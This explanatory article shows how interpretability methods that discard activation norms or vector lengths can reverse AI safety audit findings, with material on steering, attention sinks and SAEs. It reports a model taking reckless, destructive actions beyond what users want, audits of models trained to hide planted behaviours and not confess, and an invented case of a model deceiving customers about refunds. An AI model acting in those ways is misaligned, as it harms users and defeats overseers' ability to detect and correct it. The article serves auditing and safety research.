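# Explanation methods that ignore magnitudes, and the errors they cause in AI safety audits

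## What magnitude means in a neural network, and what an audit asks of it

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out which inputs or internal parts of a neural network account for its behaviour. Such methods are needed because the network itself contains no readable explanation. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude, turns text into more text by arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Many explanation methods record the direction of a quantity, or how a total divides into shares, but discard how large the quantity or total is. Often this makes no difference. In a safety audit it could in principle reverse the verdict, though few cases have been documented.

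A safety audit is meant to establish whether a model has a dangerous or forbidden property, such as a habit of deceiving its users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for third-party verification of AI developers' claims about safety and security, with access to non-public material that can include a model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) concerns the narrower practice of alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits that idea to Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave and then measured how well various techniques helped auditors diagnose it. Some developers already publish conclusions based on models' internals. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that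 interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

### Activations and the stream they travel in

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the activation by its norm gives its direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (6, 8) has the same direction and twice the norm. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) separates activations in this way, and its experiments suggest that norm and direction have partly different functions.

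Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) splits an activation into its norm r and its direction u, a vector of length 1. Let s be a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. The cosine score is the dot product of u and s, which equals the cosine of the angle between them, a number c between −1 and 1. The projection score is r × c, the distance the activation extends along the concept's direction, so it scales with the norm.

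Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and its norm tends to grow as layers add to it. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

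Attention carries information from one token to another. A single attention unit, or head, compares the current token with itself and each earlier token, and gives each an attention weight between 0 and 1. These weights sum to 1. The head also transforms each token's activation with a learned matrix, then outputs the sum of the transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and also output a sum of vectors multiplied by coefficients. A final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

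Most modern models place normalisation layers before these computations. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction. Both give the next computation a vector of roughly standard length, which can make the norm of the whole stream irrelevant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the model as left with a "largely directional" budget. But the division scales every part of the sum by the same factor, so it preserves their relative sizes.

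### A part's effect as a product

Since so much of a transformer consists of adding vectors, one can take a single term out of a sum and ask what it does. Call its coefficient a and the vector it multiplies v. A later computation that reads the stream along some direction takes a dot product with the term, and the result factors into three pieces:

effect = a × ‖v‖ × alignment

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and alignment is the dot product of the unit vector in v's direction with the vector that the later computation reads along. Alignment is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero when it is exactly 90 degrees, and negative when it is greater.

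*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact form when the later computation is the final one. A feed-forward neuron's effect on a token's logit is its activation value times the dot product of its output vector with that token's column in the final matrix. For an attention head, the attention weight replaces the neuron's activation value, and the transformed activation replaces the output vector. Between middle layers, the alignment factor comes from what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, the product of one layer's writing matrix and a later layer's reading matrix.

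Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.9, its transformed vector has length 0.2, and the alignment is 0.5. Its effect is the product of these numbers, 0.09. Another token has a weight of 0.1, a vector of length 8, and the same alignment, so its effect is 0.4. Judging by weight alone would make the first token seem nine times as important as the second, although its effect is less than a quarter as large.

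The product treats the normalisation factor as a constant and covers only the direct effect at one point of reading. Later layers can amplify or cancel a contribution, and Ferrando and colleagues note that some components compensate when an experimenter disables another. The split between coefficient and length is also partly a convention. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, each with its own coefficient. Halving a coefficient and doubling the length of its vector leaves the sum unchanged, so a coefficient reported without that length has no fixed unit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, point out that an SAE trained to keep its coefficients small could do so by lengthening its vectors, and they include the vector's length in the training penalty to prevent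 this.

### Which factor each method drops

Five families of explanation method each leave out part of the product. Raw attention analysis reports only the weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made the basic objection that a large weight on a vector of nearly zero length contributes almost nothing.

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects the output, calculated, for instance, by multiplying each input value by the output's sensitivity to it. Plotting software commonly divides the map by its largest value to fill the colour scale, so a map that peaks at 0.001 can look the same as one that peaks at 10.

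Cosine scores discard the norm of the activation, sometimes on purpose. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) detects harmful prompts by angle alone. It argues that distance would mix up a prompt's meaning with how intensely the activation expresses it, and with the growth of the norm from layer to layer.

The magnitude of an SAE feature's contribution depends on both its coefficient and its decoder norm, the length of the vector that the coefficient multiplies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced a training recipe that lets decoder norms vary, and redefined a feature's activation as the coefficient times the decoder norm. Anyone who reads only the coefficient from such an SAE leaves out the decoder norm.

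The newest family of methods has a language model describe an activation in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) adds the activation v to the describing model's vector h at a placeholder token, using the rule h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖. This removes the norm of v, so that vectors from different sources arrive at the same scale without separate calibration. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise rescales every activation to a fixed length. Anthropic has used this second method in audits of Claude models before release.

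| Method | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | Coefficient | Length of the transformed vector; alignment |
| Rescaled saliency maps | Shares of the effect within one map | Total size of the effect |
| Cosine scores | Alignment with a chosen direction | Norm of the activation |
| Unscaled feature activations | Coefficient | Decoder norm; alignment |
| Verbal explanations of rescaled activations | Whatever the describing model draws from the direction | Norm of the activation |

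A cosine score measures only alignment with a direction the analyst chose, which may not match any direction the model reads. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect a property, have the same limitation. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

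An auditor examining deception, for example, may want to know whether it is present at all, how strongly it affects the output, or whether it is stronger in one input or model than in another. Each question needs a different quantity. Templeton and colleagues test a feature's presence and effect separately. They check that the concept reliably appears in the text when the feature is active, and then, in a different experiment, that changing the feature changes what the model does. They also warn against reading much into the mere existence of a deception feature, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

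The direction of an activation can be enough to show whether a concept is present. If an activation has a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that separates deceptive statements from honest ones, doubling its norm changes neither the cosine nor the classification. Many audit verdicts concern only whether something is present. Examples are Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and the scoring rule in *AuditBench*, under which an automated investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses names the model's hidden behaviour. Magnitude still matters when activations are weak. Templeton and colleagues found that features track their concept less faithfully as they activate more weakly, so a weak match in direction may mean little.

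Such a score cannot measure the effect on the output. Suppose two layers write vectors with the same direction into the same stream, one of length 2 and the other of length 20. The second vector's direct contribution is ten times the first's, but their cosines with any concept are identical, so no formula applied to the cosine can recover the difference.

Ignoring magnitude can reverse a comparison between inputs. Suppose an activation on one input has norm 10 and cosine 0.3, and an activation on another has norm 4 and cosine 0.6. The cosine ranks the second input higher, but the projection scores, 3 and 2.4, rank the first higher. Which order describes the model better depends on whether its later layers preserve the difference in norm, so restoring the magnitude does not automatically correct the ranking.

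Auditors can also compare by counting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimate how often a model suspects that it is being tested by taking 50 tokens from each transcript and checking whether any of the resulting explanations mentions a test. They recommend using the figure to compare conditions, but do not treat it as a calibrated level of belief. It helps somewhat with the comparison because it measures how often the suspicion appears, but it does not measure how strong the suspicion is in any one activation.

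### What counts as a reversal

A flipped verdict is good evidence against a magnitude-free method only under strict conditions. The term reversal applies here when three of them hold:

1. Both verdicts concern the same model and the same data.
2. The analyst restores the missing magnitude and changes nothing else.
3. Evidence from outside the explanation method supports the new verdict.

If the analyst also moved to another layer or retrained the probe, either change could explain the flip. Without outside evidence, the analyst knows only that the two methods disagree.

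Outside evidence comes from intervention tests or from known ground truth. In an intervention test, the experimenter changes an input or an internal part of the model and measures how its behaviour changes, for example by replacing one component's output with its output from a different run. These tests can also mislead, since setting a component to zero may push the model into a state it never normally enters. Ground truth is known when someone has deliberately planted the property. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models this way, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models not to confess and checked that they had learned the behaviours. An explanation that implies one of these models lacks its planted behaviour is therefore wrong, even if it looks plausible.

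Weaker findings are far more common. In a changed ranking, restoring a norm reorders a list of important tokens but does not change the auditor's verdict. In a changed picture, a heat map highlights different places, but nobody drew a conclusion from either version. An untested worry is an error that the algebra allows but that no one has looked for in a real model.

Accounting for magnitude can reverse an audit's finding. In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to grade loan applications, and the law forbids it to consider religion. When the model decides on a grade, an attention head gives a weight of 0.6 to the word naming the applicant's church and 0.1 to the stated income, so the auditor reports reliance on religion. But the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 for the church and 6 for the income. Both have an alignment of 0.5, so multiplying weight, length and alignment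 gives effects of 0.03 and 0.3. When the auditor edits the applications, the grades change with income but not with denomination, which shows that the report was a false alarm.

In the other case, a company suspects its customer-service model of lying about refunds. The auditor runs an SAE, keeps every feature with a coefficient above 1, finds nothing about deception and clears the model. The cutoff excludes a feature for withholding information, which has a coefficient of only 0.2. But that feature's decoder norm is 30, so it adds a vector of length 6 to the residual stream. The feature with the largest coefficient, 4, has a decoder norm of 0.5 and adds a vector of length 2. When the auditor sets the withholding feature to zero, the model starts telling customers the real refund policy. The original audit gave a false reassurance that would have kept a deceptive model in service.

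## When a model itself ignores the norm

An auditor who discards an activation's norm has a respectable defence, which is that the model discards it too. The argument goes like this:

1. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each sublayer (an attention layer or a feed-forward layer) reads it.
2. Normalisation takes away the stream's length, so every sublayer receives only its direction.
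3. An explanation without the norm therefore omits nothing that the model uses.

Most current models normalise the residual stream before each sublayer, so the sublayers receive little besides its direction. This does not justify ignoring magnitude in an explanation, because the model adds each sublayer's output to the original, unnormalised stream.

### Where models normalise

The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition. Most later models use pre-norm, which rescales only the copy of the stream that enters a sublayer. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes pre-norm as the default design in many modern language models and RMSNorm as the dominant normalisation operation. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rescale both the input and the output of each sublayer.

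That paper lists OLMo 2 alongside the Gemma models, but the developers' own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives a different formula:

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

OLMo 2 normalises the attention layer's output but not its input, so the layer receives the residual stream vector x at its full length. The model also normalises the queries and keys, so the attention weights do not depend on the norm of x, but the value vectors they multiply still do.

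An analyst who overlooks a model's output normalisation gets the sizes of its components' contributions wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traces a model's refusals to individual attention heads. In the OLMo models, a calculation that skipped the output normalisation gave head contributions that added up to 3.05 times the correct total. Including the normalisation brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, had a ratio of 1.0008 without any correction. The error did not change the paper's conclusions, because its decisive test replaced activations directly and gave the same result in both runs.

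### What a sublayer receives

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write RMSNorm as:

RMSNorm(x) = √d × (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

The activation x has d entries, g is a learned list of d gains, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If x becomes ten times longer, the norm that divides it also grows tenfold, so the output stays the same. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only for activations close to zero. The attention layer's matrices can absorb the gains. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) concludes that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to rescaling every activation to length 1 and then applying attention with different parameters. LayerNorm also cancels a common factor.

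Suppose a layer adds a concept vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10, and does the same for another token whose stream has length 100. The projection on the concept is 5 both times. The cosines are very different:

5 / √(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.45

5 / √(100² + 5²) ≈ 0.05

In the next sublayer's input, each token's component along the concept is its cosine multiplied by √d, if all gains equal 1. With d = 4,096, the two components are about 28.6 and 3.2. An auditor who reported projection scores would call the concept equally strong in both tokens, although the next sublayer receives about nine times as much of it from one as from the other. Dividing by the norm corrects the explanation in this case.

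The cosine gives the right answer here because it depends on the ratio of 5 to 10 or 5 to 100. It discards the overall scale but still reflects how large the concept vector is compared with everything else in the stream.

### Measuring a push against the stream

The same arithmetic governs steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva derive the push α that gives an activation of norm r a chosen cosine γ with a concept, starting from a cosine of c:

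α = r × (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The length of the vector the experimenter has to add is proportional to r. Reaching a cosine of 0.45 in the stream of length 100 takes a vector of length 50 instead of 5.

In experiments, the absolute size of a push is a poor guide to its effect unless it is compared with the activation norm. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports the same qualitative effects from a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model when both pushes were the same fraction of the average stream norm. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers verb tense and aspect, the strength of a feature stayed roughly constant relative to the activation norm while its absolute size grew from layer to layer. Many experimenters therefore state the push as a ratio. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides it by the typical size of the stream at the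 chosen layer, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets it as a fraction of each activation's own norm.

The choice of unit can create or remove a finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With an unscaled direction and one fixed coefficient, larger models appeared steadily easier to steer. But the length of that direction varied between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength of the push differed between models. When they instead set each push as a fraction of the norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), which is not a significant trend.

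This falls short of a reversal. Correcting either the measure of success or the choice of layer and strength also removed the trend, so the units were only one of several causes. The interval is still consistent with a moderate rise.

Relative units also cause problems. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its pushes by each layer's activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficient therefore produced a push about 2.5 times as large at the later layer, and the model's text became incoherent. Pushes equal to the same share of the norm evidently need not have equal effects. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that two network sites differed in their influence on refusal, but the difference vanished when they matched the pushes in absolute size.

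### Why direction is not enough

Normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the terms in the residual stream, so an explanation that first rescales each term to length 1 removes a difference that the model keeps. The fact that a model normalises therefore does not justify ignoring the different lengths of the vectors that an attention head adds together.

A very large entry in an activation can weaken the other entries. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) studies video generators in which a few entries of an activation are enormous. A huge entry increases the activation's norm, and normalisation divides every entry by that norm, so the remaining entries become smaller. Erasing the huge entry at selected tokens made the sublayers' updates there stronger, and amplifying it made them weaker.

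A further difficulty is that a difference in norm that one sublayer ignores can become a difference in direction at the next. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, write the pre-norm update as the old stream plus a function of the normalised stream. If two tokens' streams have the same direction but lengths of 10 and 100, the sublayer receives identical inputs and writes identical outputs. If each output has length 5 and lies at right angles to the stream, the short stream turns by about 27 degrees and the long one by about 3. The next normalisation preserves this difference in direction, so the next sublayer receives different inputs for the two tokens.

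Figliolia and Millidge argue that a sublayer can fit the size of its output only to the average token, because it has no information about the norm of the particular token. Its update will be too small for an unusually long stream and too large for an unusually short one. The stream also tends to grow with depth, so later layers have to write longer vectors to have the same influence.

Their remedy indicates what a transformer would need for the original argument to hold. If the model multiplied each sublayer's output by the current norm before adding it to the stream, the new direction would depend only on the old direction. This simple version was highly unstable in training. Their working design removes the part of each output that is parallel to the stream, controls the length of what remains, and carries the norm separately. It outperformed ordinary transformers, by a wider margin in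 deeper models. The norm still matters in this design because it controls how sharply the model's final probabilities favour the leading token.

Ordinary models also use the norm to adjust their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that write long vectors almost entirely in directions that the final matrix maps nearly to zero, so they have hardly any direct effect on the logits but do lengthen the residual stream. As *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) explains, the final LayerNorm then scales everything down, which keeps the ranking of tokens but makes their probabilities more even. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as probable as the second. If the longer stream halves both logits, the first is only about 2.7 times as probable. An auditor who treated the normalisation factor as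 a constant would wrongly conclude that these neurons do almost nothing. Versions of the models without LayerNorm lack this mechanism.

### Truthfulness and toxicity without the norm

A concept may still be recognisable by direction alone. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on the same activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the norms alone.

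The appendix gives the accuracies. These are the results on truthfulness and toxicity for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Truthfulness: raw | Unit length | Norm only | Toxicity: raw | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.6 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 86.0 | 85.5 | 50.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 47.1 |
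| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.9 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. The norm-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

This test was more demanding for some models than for others. At the last token of a prompt, the norms in the Llama and Qwen models had a standard deviation of only 6% to 9% of their average, so dividing by the norm removed little information, and a linear probe can compensate for the change of scale. For Gemma the figure was about 53%, so rescaling could have made its probes much less accurate. It did not, but Gemma's probes were also the weakest, and the one for truthfulness had little accuracy to lose.

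The finding covers truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and it supports dropping the norm when the auditor wants to know whether a concept of this kind is present. The authors caution that more complex behaviours may have a different geometry. Telling true answers from false ones is also easier than detecting when a model lies on purpose, and a deception probe needs a threshold as well as a direction.

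Aparin and Gaintseva then found a use for the norm. They steered the models by rotating each activation to a fixed cosine with the concept, and multiplied its norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. They measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

| Cosine with the concept | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
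|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longest activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs, while success at steering towards the concept varied by only about 2.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that a longer vector leaves more room for the other information a model needs to write coherently. This is still a hypothesis, but the algebra limits where the effect can arise. The four activations in each row have the same direction, so a pre-norm sublayer receives the same input from all of them. The difference must therefore arise when the model adds later sublayer outputs to streams of different lengths.

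The 1.8-fold gap between 151.8 and 83.5 matters less in practice than its size suggests. A model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is already badly damaged, and the norm made almost no difference under gentle steering.

### Exchanging directions and norms

Probing cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe detects, so the case for direction also needs intervention tests. Naihin and Stambler ran one to support their proposal for an SAE that scores features mainly by cosine. At each of three layers of Qwen3-8B, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts. They swapped the directions of the two activations while keeping the norms in place, and separately swapped the norms while keeping the directions in place. Swapping the directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping the norms, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how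 much one probability distribution differs from another.

The ratio grew with depth, from 87 to 2,560 across the three layers. Naihin and Stambler attribute the growth to deeper layers having fewer layers after them in which a norm can still influence direction. This fits the mechanism Figliolia and Millidge describe.

The figure of 219 overstates the case for ignoring the norm, because the two exchanges do not move the activations equally far. Suppose two activations at right angles have norms of 100 and 110. Exchanging their norms moves each activation by 10, whereas exchanging their directions moves each by more than 140. In another test, Naihin and Stambler either gave an activation a random new direction or multiplied its norm by a factor of 0.5 to 5. The new direction did 11.6 times as much damage at layer 27 and 3.5 times as much at layer 18, but only 2.2 times as much at layer 9,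 so the norm was far from negligible there.

They also removed individual directions from the stream and compared how well the cosine and the dot product predicted the effect on the output. The cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of the directions at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Some of that advantage came from comparing tokens with very different norms; among tokens of similar norm, the cosine was better only 40% to 70% of the time. In three models that use LayerNorm, the cosine predicted well in shallow layers but was better only 40% to 57% of the time in deep ones. The paper suggests, without testing it, that subtracting the average lets some information about the norm through. LayerNorm's formula gives reason to doubt this, since doubling the whole activation leaves the output unchanged.

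*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, by Vardhan and Sai Teja, makes a fairer comparison by rotating or rescaling activations so that they move the same distance. Vardhan and Sai Teja did this at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small LayerNorm model whose activations typically have norms of 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, rotation increased the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling did, but at a distance of 20 the ratio fell to 1.4. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* likewise reports that scrambling the direction of one large component of the residual stream disrupted the output far more than shrinking it, provided the shrinking did not destroy the activation outright.

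The Pythia result was reversed for grammar. The test measured how often the model preferred sentences in which the verb agreed with its subject, and the undisturbed model did so 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, rescaling lowered its accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by only 1.6. Yet a probe could identify a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone, compared with 82.3% from the full activation and 29.7% from the norm alone. The norm therefore added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy, even though changing it harmed the model's grammar more than changing the direction did. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes likewise show that truthfulness and toxicity can be read from direction, but not that the norm is irrelevant to how a model uses them.

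Results also differ between architectures. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small rescalings increased the prediction error about five times as much as rotations of the same size. This is hard to reconcile with the normalisation argument, because RMSNorm removes the overall length from every sublayer's input. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference, but one RMSNorm model is not enough evidence to confirm this.

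### A rule for dropping the norm

An auditor may drop the norm of the whole stream if the model normalises the stream at that point and the auditor only wants to know whether a concept is present or how strongly the next sublayer receives it. The auditor still has to keep the lengths of the separate terms in the stream, because the model preserves their proportions. The auditor also has to keep the stream's own norm when estimating how much the later layers can change the result or how confident the output will be.

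For any other question, the auditor should test whether the norm matters by holding the activation's direction fixed, varying its norm over the range that occurs in normal use, and running the rest of the model. If the behaviour under audit does not change, the explanation can leave the norm out.

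## Attention weights without the size of what they carry

A map of attention weights leaves out the lengths of the vectors that a head adds together. An auditor who reads the map as a ranking of the words a model relied on is assuming that those vectors are about equally long. That assumption is far from true for some tokens, as researchers have shown in BERT, an early transformer, and in current language models. Hardly anyone has gone back to an audit that used attention weights to check whether its conclusion still holds.

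### A head's output as a sum

To update token i, a head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from each token j that it can look at. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights α_ij. Separately, the head multiplies each activation x_j by a learned matrix W_V and adds a learned offset b_V, which gives the token's value vector. It then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix W_O:

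y_i = ( Σ_j α_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) ) W_O

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so Kobayashi and colleagues move W_O inside the sum:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Each token adds its transformed vector f(x_j), multiplied by its attention weight α_ij, to the attention output. The length of this contribution is exactly α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖. Kobayashi and colleagues propose reporting this length, the norm-weighted attention, instead of α_ij.

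For example, a weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a transformed vector of length 6 contributes one of length 1.2.

The outputs of all the heads in a layer are also summed, so a token's contribution to the layer is the length of the sum of its weighted vectors across heads. Averaging the raw weights over heads instead counts every head equally, even when some write longer vectors than others.

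In a pre-norm model, x_j is the normalised copy of the residual stream, so a token with a very large activation can still add almost nothing to the attention output.

### Separator tokens in BERT

BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and its input includes separator tokens, which mark the end of each passage and don't represent words. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that these separators received remarkably large attention weights. They suggested that a head puts its weight on the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, and that the head then adds nothing, an operation they called a no-op. If they are right, reading the weights literally would wrongly suggest that BERT gathers much of its information from its own formatting marks.

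Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same data, 992 sequences of two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens each. They recorded both the weight and the norm-weighted attention in all 144 heads of the base version of BERT. As in the earlier analysis, the weights were large for separators, the special token that opens each input, commas and full stops. When the weights were multiplied by vector length, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small.

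Separators that received more weight tended to have shorter transformed vectors, which counteracted the extra weight. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for everything else. Correcting for length makes a modest difference for a typical token, since the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean, but in the most uneven head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

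Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words almost entirely through vector length, which a map of attention weights omits.

The separator result counts as a reversal because the analysts kept the same model and sequences and restored only the vectors' lengths, and because outside evidence supports it. Kobayashi and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues' finding that changing the separators' weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. But no safety claim depended on the result, and the literal reading of the weights that it overturned was one Clark and colleagues had already doubted. The result also supported their no-op hypothesis.

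The second experiment had a reference answer to compare with. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and used the attention from English to German words to work out which words translate each other. They did this by taking the German word with the largest weight, or the largest norm-weighted attention, for each English word. The alignment error rate measures disagreement with a hand-made alignment, so lower is better. A model of this kind reads in the last English word before it predicts the next one, and either of the two can serve as the word to align. The error rates, in per cent, are averages over five training runs:

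| English word to align | Weights: average layer | Weights: best layer | Norm-weighted: average layer | Norm-weighted: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word being predicted | 68.4 | 47.7 | 62.9 | 41.4 |
| The word just read in | 68.5 | 29.8 | 60.4 | 25.0 |

Norm weighting lowered the alignment error in every comparison. The best result, 25.0%, beat the standard alignment program fast_align (28.4%) but not GIZA++ (21.0%). This weakens the conclusion, which earlier studies drew from weights alone, that a transformer's attention gives only noisy alignments. In the best layer, most of the improvement came from aligning the word just read in instead of the word being predicted, which reduced the error by 17.9 points. Norm weighting reduced it by another 4.8.

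A large contribution did not always indicate a good alignment. The layer with the largest average contributions had an alignment error of 25.0% for the word just read in and 83.0% for the word being predicted. The hand-made alignment records which words correspond in meaning, and these may not be the words the model used.

### Attention sinks in current models

Attention sinks are the counterpart in today's language models to BERT's separators. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as token positions, most often the first, that receive a disproportionate share of attention in small and large models alike. The first token is an obvious candidate because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never updates the first token with information from the rest of the text, and that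 models learn to give early tokens high attention but short value vectors.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why this amounts to a no-op. A sum of vectors cannot be longer than the sum of their lengths, so

‖y_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖

If most of the weight falls on very short vectors, the attention layer's output is short and the residual stream passes through nearly unchanged.

Attention sinks are hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learnable sink to a model so that the first real token would not have to serve as one. The new sink absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the dominant sink in others, and the final design omits the learnable sink.

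*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measured how far attention weights mislead in the Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received an average weight of 0.708. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it carries reduced this to 0.159, and a measure that also accounts for direction gave 0.142. The 0.159 is not strictly a share, because products of weight and length need not sum to 1. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 0.632, 0.147 and 0.243, so accounting for direction raised the estimate. The paper's table gives the same figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models, which may be a copying error. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found short sink vectors across a range of architectures and sizes, so they are not specific to Llama. According to that paper, treating the largest attention weights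 as a uniform signal of relevance is a "category error".

An auditor who looks only at the words with the highest attention weights can also make the opposite mistake and miss a token that has a low weight but a large effect. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) found many tokens in GPT-2 that received little attention but had value vectors long enough to dominate the weighted sum.

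According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), only some sinks influence the computation much, and a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. So identifying a sink doesn't replace measuring the length of its value vector.

### Whether a short sink vector matters

Deleting the first token from the attention map would be convenient for an auditor, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) offers some support for doing so. It set the first token's value vector to zero in the heads where that token received more than 0.75 of the attention, and concluded that in such heads the vector carries no useful meaning and serves mainly to absorb surplus weight.

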